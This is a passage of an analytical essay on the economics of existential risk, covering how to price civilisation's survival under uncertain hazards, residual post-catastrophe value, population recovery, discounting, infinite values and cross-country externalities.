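Nobody knows which path risk will follow, so the value of survival has to be an average over the possible paths. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter cites the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate largely determines the value of the distant future. The commenter argues that Thorstad's conclusion would require near certainty that civilisation can't reach a safe state.

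Suppose this century's risk is 20 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that risk will fall to 0.01 percent a century afterwards and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent. Surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries if risk falls and five if it doesn't, or about 1,000 on average. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 200 centuries, compared with one if risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. An analyst who averaged the *risks* would assume a later risk of 18 percent a century and conclude that removing this century's risk was worth only 1.1 centuries.

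Uncertainty doesn't make a safe century more valuable, however, if the dangerous worlds stay dangerous. Suppose the risk is either 20 percent a century forever or 0.1 percent a century forever, with equal probability. This century's average risk is about 10 percent and the average price is about 500 centuries, so multiplying them gives a safe century a value of 50 centuries. The correct value is one century, because that is what a safe century is worth in each case. The multiplication combines the large risk of one world with the long future of the other. Another commenter warned against "borrowing" in this way.

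Another reply in that discussion is that survival is evidence of safety, but the same example shows the limits of this reply. If civilisation survives ten centuries, the chance that it lives in the dangerous world drops from 50 to about 10 percent. The expected risk for the following century is then about 2 percent instead of 10. This is a good reason to reject a constant forecast of risk, but it doesn't make a safe century today more valuable. A safe century would be more valuable only if there were a real chance that a world that is dangerous now would become safe.

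*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that reducing risk would still have enormous value if Thorstad's considerations lowered that value a hundredfold. If there is a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. This expected value calculation is correct if the 0.01 percent already accounts for later risks. But the shadow price then depends almost entirely on a one in 10,000 possibility, and some decision theorists reject giving so much weight to tiny probabilities of huge gains.

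### Whether there is evidence that risk will fall

Thorstad argues that pessimists need to give a reason to expect a large fall in risk. They think risk is high because technology has become more destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent.

Thorstad considers the hope that humanity will become wiser, but finds the likely improvements too small. The largest countries each contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of them does now. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI. Some forum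 commenters are more hopeful about colonies, and about cheap disease detection and AI systems that could enforce treaties for very long periods. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period.

Commenters also disagreed about the burden of proof. One argued that pessimists already accept the surprising claim, which is that risk is high now. Because humanity's long history shows that risk used to be low, this commenter thought a return to low risk would be no stranger than a permanent change. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present level of risk is more likely to last, and that only a careful look at technology could settle the matter.

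In the same discussion, Thorstad said that a real chance of surviving forever usually requires risk to keep falling at least exponentially, though a slower decline can be enough. If the risks in successive centuries are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving them all is exactly one half.

Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but he raises several objections to the earlier version of the model. In that version, consumption drives the hazard, whereas pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes optimal policy, although each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

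Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model withstands his criticism. It does answer the objection about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly. But the model still assumes effective safety measures and optimal policy, so it shows how risk could fall but isn't evidence that it will.

The discount rate determines how much this disagreement matters. With utility constant at 1 a year and a risk of 20 percent a century forever, survival is worth 45.0 years of welfare to a planner who discounts at 2 percent a year. Ending all risk after the first century would raise that to 45.5. For a planner who doesn't discount, the same change would raise the value of survival from about 450 years of welfare to infinity.

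## Checking whether the price really is the value of the world

A correctly calculated v can still be the wrong price for survival. The formula assumes that catastrophe leaves nothing of value and that the danger is not evidence about how good the future would be. It also assumes a planner who adds up expected welfare over time, counts everybody's losses and gets a finite total. When one of these assumptions fails, changing the derivation usually gives the right price.

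### When something is left after the catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe at date t leaves a future worth W, discounted to t. Survivors might rebuild, or other minds might flourish in humanity's place. Catastrophe happens at the rate δS, so the planner's objective becomes

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}S_t\left(u(C_t)+\delta_t W_t\right)dt,$$

and the Hamiltonian becomes

$$H = S\,u(C)+\delta S\,W - v\,\delta S = S\,u(C)-(v-W)\,\delta S.$$

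Each unit of survival probability lost now costs v and brings W. In the first-order condition, v − W therefore replaces v:

$$A\,u'(C)=(v-W)\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial x}.$$

If v is 70 and W is 20, the price of safety is 50, and a percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.5 instead of 0.7. With logarithmic utility and β at 2, the hazard the planner accepts rises from 0.71 to 1 percent a year.

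The 70 must itself include whatever later catastrophes would leave behind. If utility, the hazard and W are constant, then

$$v=\frac{u+\delta W}{\rho+\delta},\qquad v-W=\frac{u-\rho W}{\rho+\delta}.$$

With a utility of 1, a discount rate of 0.02, a hazard of 0.01 and a W of 15, the correct price is 23.3. Subtracting 15 from the original v of 33.3 would give 18.3, which undervalues safety by about a fifth.

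The term ρW is the steady flow of utility that would be worth W. Subtracting it from u has the same effect as setting the zero of utility at the level people would have after the catastrophe. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) does this for a climate collapse, setting utility to zero at a fixed post-collapse level of consumption, which is about an eighth of initial output per person in its simulation.

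This version of the formula can also price disasters short of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that a stable global totalitarian regime could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. It also argues against treating every future as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, partly because different groups may end up sharing the world's resources. W could then lie anywhere between zero and v, and each danger needs its own value of W.

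Leaving W out is harmless if it is small compared with v, but otherwise it can change a decision. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. In one version of his model, which uses experts' forecasts of the risk, speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. If those 100 years measure only what a collapse would destroy, and the future after a collapse would still be worth 30 years, then the whole future would have to be worth more than 130 years for faster science to do more harm than good.

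W depends strongly on the discount rate. Suppose a collapse removes all welfare for a century, after which civilisation has an 80 percent chance of regaining a future worth as much as v is today. W is then 11 percent of v at a discount rate of 2 percent, but 72 percent of v at a rate of 0.1 percent. A patient planner therefore needs to know much more about the chances of recovery than an impatient one does.

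### Whether a smaller population would recover

Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everybody is far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept for the sake of argument that all generations count equally, but question whether the population would recover.

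Their model has policymakers who care only about people alive today and a philanthropist who counts all present and future lives. The policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks until the last dollar spent on each saves the same expected number of current lives. The philanthropist then has a small amount to add. The benefit of adding it to any one risk is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{share of all present and future lives lost}}{\text{share of current lives lost}}.$$

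For extinction, both shares are 100 percent and the ratio is 1. If a disaster would kill half of humanity and leave the population half as large forever, W is half of v, so preventing it is worth half as much per unit of probability as preventing extinction. But the policymakers' last dollar on this disaster lowers its probability by twice as much as their last dollar on extinction does, because they stopped spending when the last dollar on each saved the same number of current lives. The philanthropist therefore gains equally from spending on either risk.

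Extinction takes priority only if smaller disasters have a ratio below 1, which requires at least a partial recovery. Three models of fertility give different answers:

- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more resources each and can afford more children, so the population returns to its old level.
- If social norms fix the size of families, nothing makes up for the loss, and the ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.
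- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, a labour shortage raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 percent, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35 percent.

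They warn against relying on the calibration, and their more general argument doesn't need it. If a nuclear war destroys half the population and half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. With constant returns to scale, wages don't change, so economic models of fertility without a resource limit predict no extra births to replace the dead.

The same reasoning suggests that saving lives and adding capital in proportion would permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost at $45,000 per life: $5,000 for bed nets against malaria and $40,000 for one person's share of the world's capital. A gift of $100 would then save 0.0022 of a life. Assuming, as they do, that the future holds 10²⁴ lives and that the population stays larger by the same proportion throughout, the gift would add 275 billion lives. A comparable published estimate for biosecurity spending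 is 200 million.

The figure of 10²⁴ lives makes this comparison hard to believe. At today's population, with lives of 80 years, it would take 10¹⁶ years for that many people to live, whereas Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least a billion years. The estimate must therefore assume a far larger population at some point. If resources eventually limit that population, the Malthusian model applies and the effect of today's extra lives disappears. Alexandrie and Eden say that Malthusian conditions might return, though they note that fertility is now below replacement in many countries. They present the calculation as an illustration.

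The argument also works only if policymakers spend something on every risk and divide their money well. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, cheap ways to prevent it may remain. Whether or not they do, the argument is about whether a dollar could do as much good elsewhere, and it leaves the price of avoiding extinction at v.

### When the future is worth less than nothing

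If v is negative, survival lowers expected welfare and the first-order condition implies no spending on safety. In their proof that an optimal plan exists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider trial prices low enough to turn negative, and at those prices the planner consumes everything. The true price in their model is always positive, because potential consumption starts above the level at which life has zero utility and then grows.

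Zero spending on safety doesn't show that v is negative, since the planner in the paper's simulation spends nothing at year 75, when v is about 70. We can test whether v is negative by making safety more productive in the model. The planner will start to buy safety once it is productive enough if v is positive, but will refuse even free safety if v is negative. If the catastrophe leaves a value W, the planner will refuse free safety whenever W exceeds v.

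Since v is an average, it can be positive even if some possible futures are terrible. For example, a 70 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of one worth −50 give a v of 55. But a particular safety measure might mostly save civilisation in the cases where its future would be bad.

### Which futures a safety measure saves

Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that deflecting an asteroid saves an average future, because an asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one, whereas preventing a world war mostly saves violent worlds. Suppose the bad futures in the example above are the violent ones and only they face a risk of war. Deflecting an asteroid is then worth 55 per unit of probability, and preventing a war is worth −50. Trammell compares the risk of war in such a case to a fuse that turns off the lights before the house burns.

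The price can be wrong even when every future is good. Suppose half of all possible worlds are safe and worth 100. The other half face a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and are worth 40 if they survive. Removing that risk lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises expected value by 2 (half of 10 percent of 40), so the gain per unit of probability removed is 40. An analyst who used the average future, worth about 70, would value removing the risk at 3.5.

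In general, if Δ is the amount by which a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe in each possible world, the price is

$$\frac{E[\Delta\,v]}{E[\Delta]}.$$

This is an average of v that gives more weight to the worlds in which the measure removes more risk. It equals the ordinary average if the measure removes the same amount of risk in every world, or if the amount it removes is unrelated to the value of the future.

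Readers of *Which World Gets Saved* objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are poor evidence of a violent nature. Under the formula, if the safe worlds in the example also faced a 2 percent risk of accidental war, and the measure removed that risk too, the price would rise from 40 to 50. Another commenter argued that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so one leader's attempt to start a war would be weak evidence about how people will behave in the distant future.

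Some measures mainly save *better* worlds. Trammell gives the example of efforts to widen people's moral concern. These lower the risk of war only if they make people more compassionate, and a compassionate world probably has a better future, so the price for such a measure would be above the average v.

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises the related objection that preventing extinction may only lead to worlds slightly better than extinct ones, without making astronomically good futures much more likely. This is plausible for a shelter that keeps a few thousand people alive through a plague that kills everyone else, so the shelter should be valued at what those survivors could rebuild. But if astronomers deflect an asteroid, civilisation carries on as before, so the whole of v is at stake.

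### When the planner dislikes a short history

Without discounting, the usual objective treats a civilisation that will certainly last 20 years as no better than one with equal chances of lasting 10 or 30, if welfare is the same each year. A planner might reasonably prefer the certain 20 years. Bommier and colleagues model this preference by giving a history that ends at date T the utility

$$\frac{1-\exp\left(-\varepsilon\int_0^T u(C_t)\,dt\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

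The parameter ε measures aversion to risk over total welfare. With u at 1 and ε at 0.05, the certain 20 years are worth 12.6 and the gamble is worth 11.7. The planner has no pure time preference but still acts as if it discounts the future, because extra welfare adds less value to a history that already contains a lot of it.

Let U be the expected value of the future, discounted in this way. The price of survival in units of consumption is then

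$$\frac{U}{u'(C)\,(1-\varepsilon U)}, \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{v}{u'(C)}.$$

The extra factor in the denominator reduces the net loss from a sacrifice, because when people consume less today, later welfare counts for slightly more.

To compare the two models, Bommier and colleagues choose ε so that both give the same discount rate when consumption and the hazard are constant. The price of survival is then 1 + θ/δ times higher in their model, where θ is the usual model's rate of pure time preference and δ is the hazard. With θ at 2 percent and δ at 0.1 percent, it is 21 times higher. For a civilisation with a steady utility of 1, the price would be 1,000 divided by marginal utility instead of 47.6 divided by marginal utility, as if the planner didn't discount at all.

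Data on saving and interest rates can't show which model is right, because both can fit the same economy as long as policy doesn't affect the hazard. Their results differ once policy can change the hazard. In the climate simulation, switching to the new model changes the recommended policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100. Bommier and colleagues don't claim that either model is better, and they note an ethical objection to theirs, that the planner may accept lower expected welfare for individuals to reduce the risk to society as a whole.

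Their planner still maximises expected utility, and for a fixed path of consumption, the objective is still linear in the survival probabilities. But they drop the assumption that the utility of a history is the sum of the utilities of its years.

Linearity itself fails under some forms of recursive utility. A recursive planner adds current utility to the certainty equivalent of the future, which is the sure value the planner would accept in exchange for the uncertain one. Bommier and colleagues mention one such form, the risk-sensitive preferences of Hansen and Sargent, with a certainty equivalent of

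$$-\frac{1}{k}\log E\left[e^{-kv}\right],$$

where k measures aversion to risk. In the single gamble over a future worth 100, the price of survival is no longer 100 whatever the odds. With k at 0.02, it is 58 when the chance of survival is 30 percent, 140 when it is 80 percent and 242 when it is 95 percent. The planner pays most for the last step towards certainty.

When danger is spread over time, civilisation is almost certain to survive any short interval. The first-order condition should therefore use the price that applies when survival is nearly certain, which is (e^(kv) − 1)/k, where v is the recursive planner's own valuation of the future. If v is 100 and k is 0.02, this price is about 319. As k shrinks to zero, the price approaches v. Without pure time preference, the formula gives the same price as Bommier and colleagues' model with ε equal to k.

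Some people put no finite price on their lives when survival is nearly certain. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses experiments in 1998 and 2009 in which people considered an offer of money to take one pill from a stack containing a deadly one. Some refused however small the probability of death. Standard utility functions can't explain this, because they imply that anyone who values the money should accept once the stack is large enough. But a planner can't take the same attitude towards extinction, because every available policy carries some risk, and refusing all risk gives no way to choose between them.

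### When the total is infinite

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the ceiling on the price of survival rises from 100 at a discount rate (ρ) of 2 percent to 2,000 at 0.1 percent. If ρ includes only natural risk, the ceiling is at least 1.7 million, and as ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears. In a model without a ceiling, v keeps growing each time the analyst extends the horizon.

The rule becomes very demanding well before v is infinite. At year 75 of the simulation, cutting consumption to 1, where life is no better than non-existence, would lower the hazard to 0.0013 percent a year. The first-order condition C^(1−γ) = βδv holds at this level of consumption when v is about 37,000. For a planner with a discount rate below about 0.005 percent, v could be that high. If it were any higher, the planner would make people today live lives worse than non-existence for the sake of later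 generations. Most people would see this as a reason to doubt the criterion.

If ρ is exactly zero and there is a positive chance of permanent survival, the planner could use the overtaking criterion, which compares the running totals of two plans. Suppose both plans approach the ceiling on utility in the long run, but one has a slightly higher chance of permanent survival. The running total of the safer plan eventually overtakes the other's, whatever finite sacrifice it required at the start. This model therefore has no best plan, because halving consumption for one more year always raises the chance of permanent survival slightly.

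Nævdal (2016), in *Catastrophes and ex post shadow prices*, shows that an infinite shadow price doesn't always justify extreme sacrifices. In his model of a fishery, the value of one more fish can grow without limit as the stock approaches zero, yet it is wrong to sacrifice almost anything to keep the stock from reaching zero. This result doesn't carry over to an infinite v. A fishery's total value can be finite even if its marginal value is infinite at one point, but the value of civilisation is linear in S, so an infinite slope means an infinite total.

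An infinite v also makes the size of the risk irrelevant. Clancy finds that experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk from biotechnology are 140 times those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. At a finite v, this gap can decide whether faster science is worthwhile. If v is infinite, any increase in extinction risk outweighs every finite benefit, so both forecasts lead to the same decision. A usable rule needs some limit, such as a small positive discount rate or a cap on what people alive today must give up.

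### Whose losses count

A person, firm or state deciding how much safety to buy will normally use its own v, which leaves out other people's losses. Suppose twenty identical countries each produce a twentieth of the world's hazard. A country that makes itself safer pays the whole cost but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. With logarithmic utility, β at 2 and v at 50, a planner for the whole world would accept a total hazard of 1 percent a year. If v stayed at 50, each country acting alone would accept 1 percent a year from its own activities, making 20 percent in total. A country whose own hazard was already below 1 percent would buy no safety. To correct this, a treaty or tax would have to charge each country for the nineteen-twentieths of the loss that falls on the others.

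The gap is wider for a firm. At the marginal price from year 75, a hundredth of a percentage point of survival probability is worth about $1.5 trillion to the world. A firm worth $1 trillion loses only $100 million in expected value from the same risk, so it would gain from a project that carried this risk and earned $200 million. The threat of lawsuits wouldn't deter the firm, because no one would survive the catastrophe to sue.

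One person can do almost nothing to change the hazard to civilisation, so for them it only adds to the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) separates this effect from that of the risk of one's own death. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but extinction would end their children's lives too. In every scenario the paper considers, extinction risk makes people more impatient. A higher risk can therefore make them less willing to give up consumption for a safer future.

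*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the choice to deploy transformative AI may rest with a few people who are unusually tolerant of risk, including existential risk. It suggests that a utility function with low curvature, and therefore no upper bound, partly reflects their tolerance. Such a function may predict what those people will do, but a planner who used it to set policy would be applying their tolerance for risk to everyone else.
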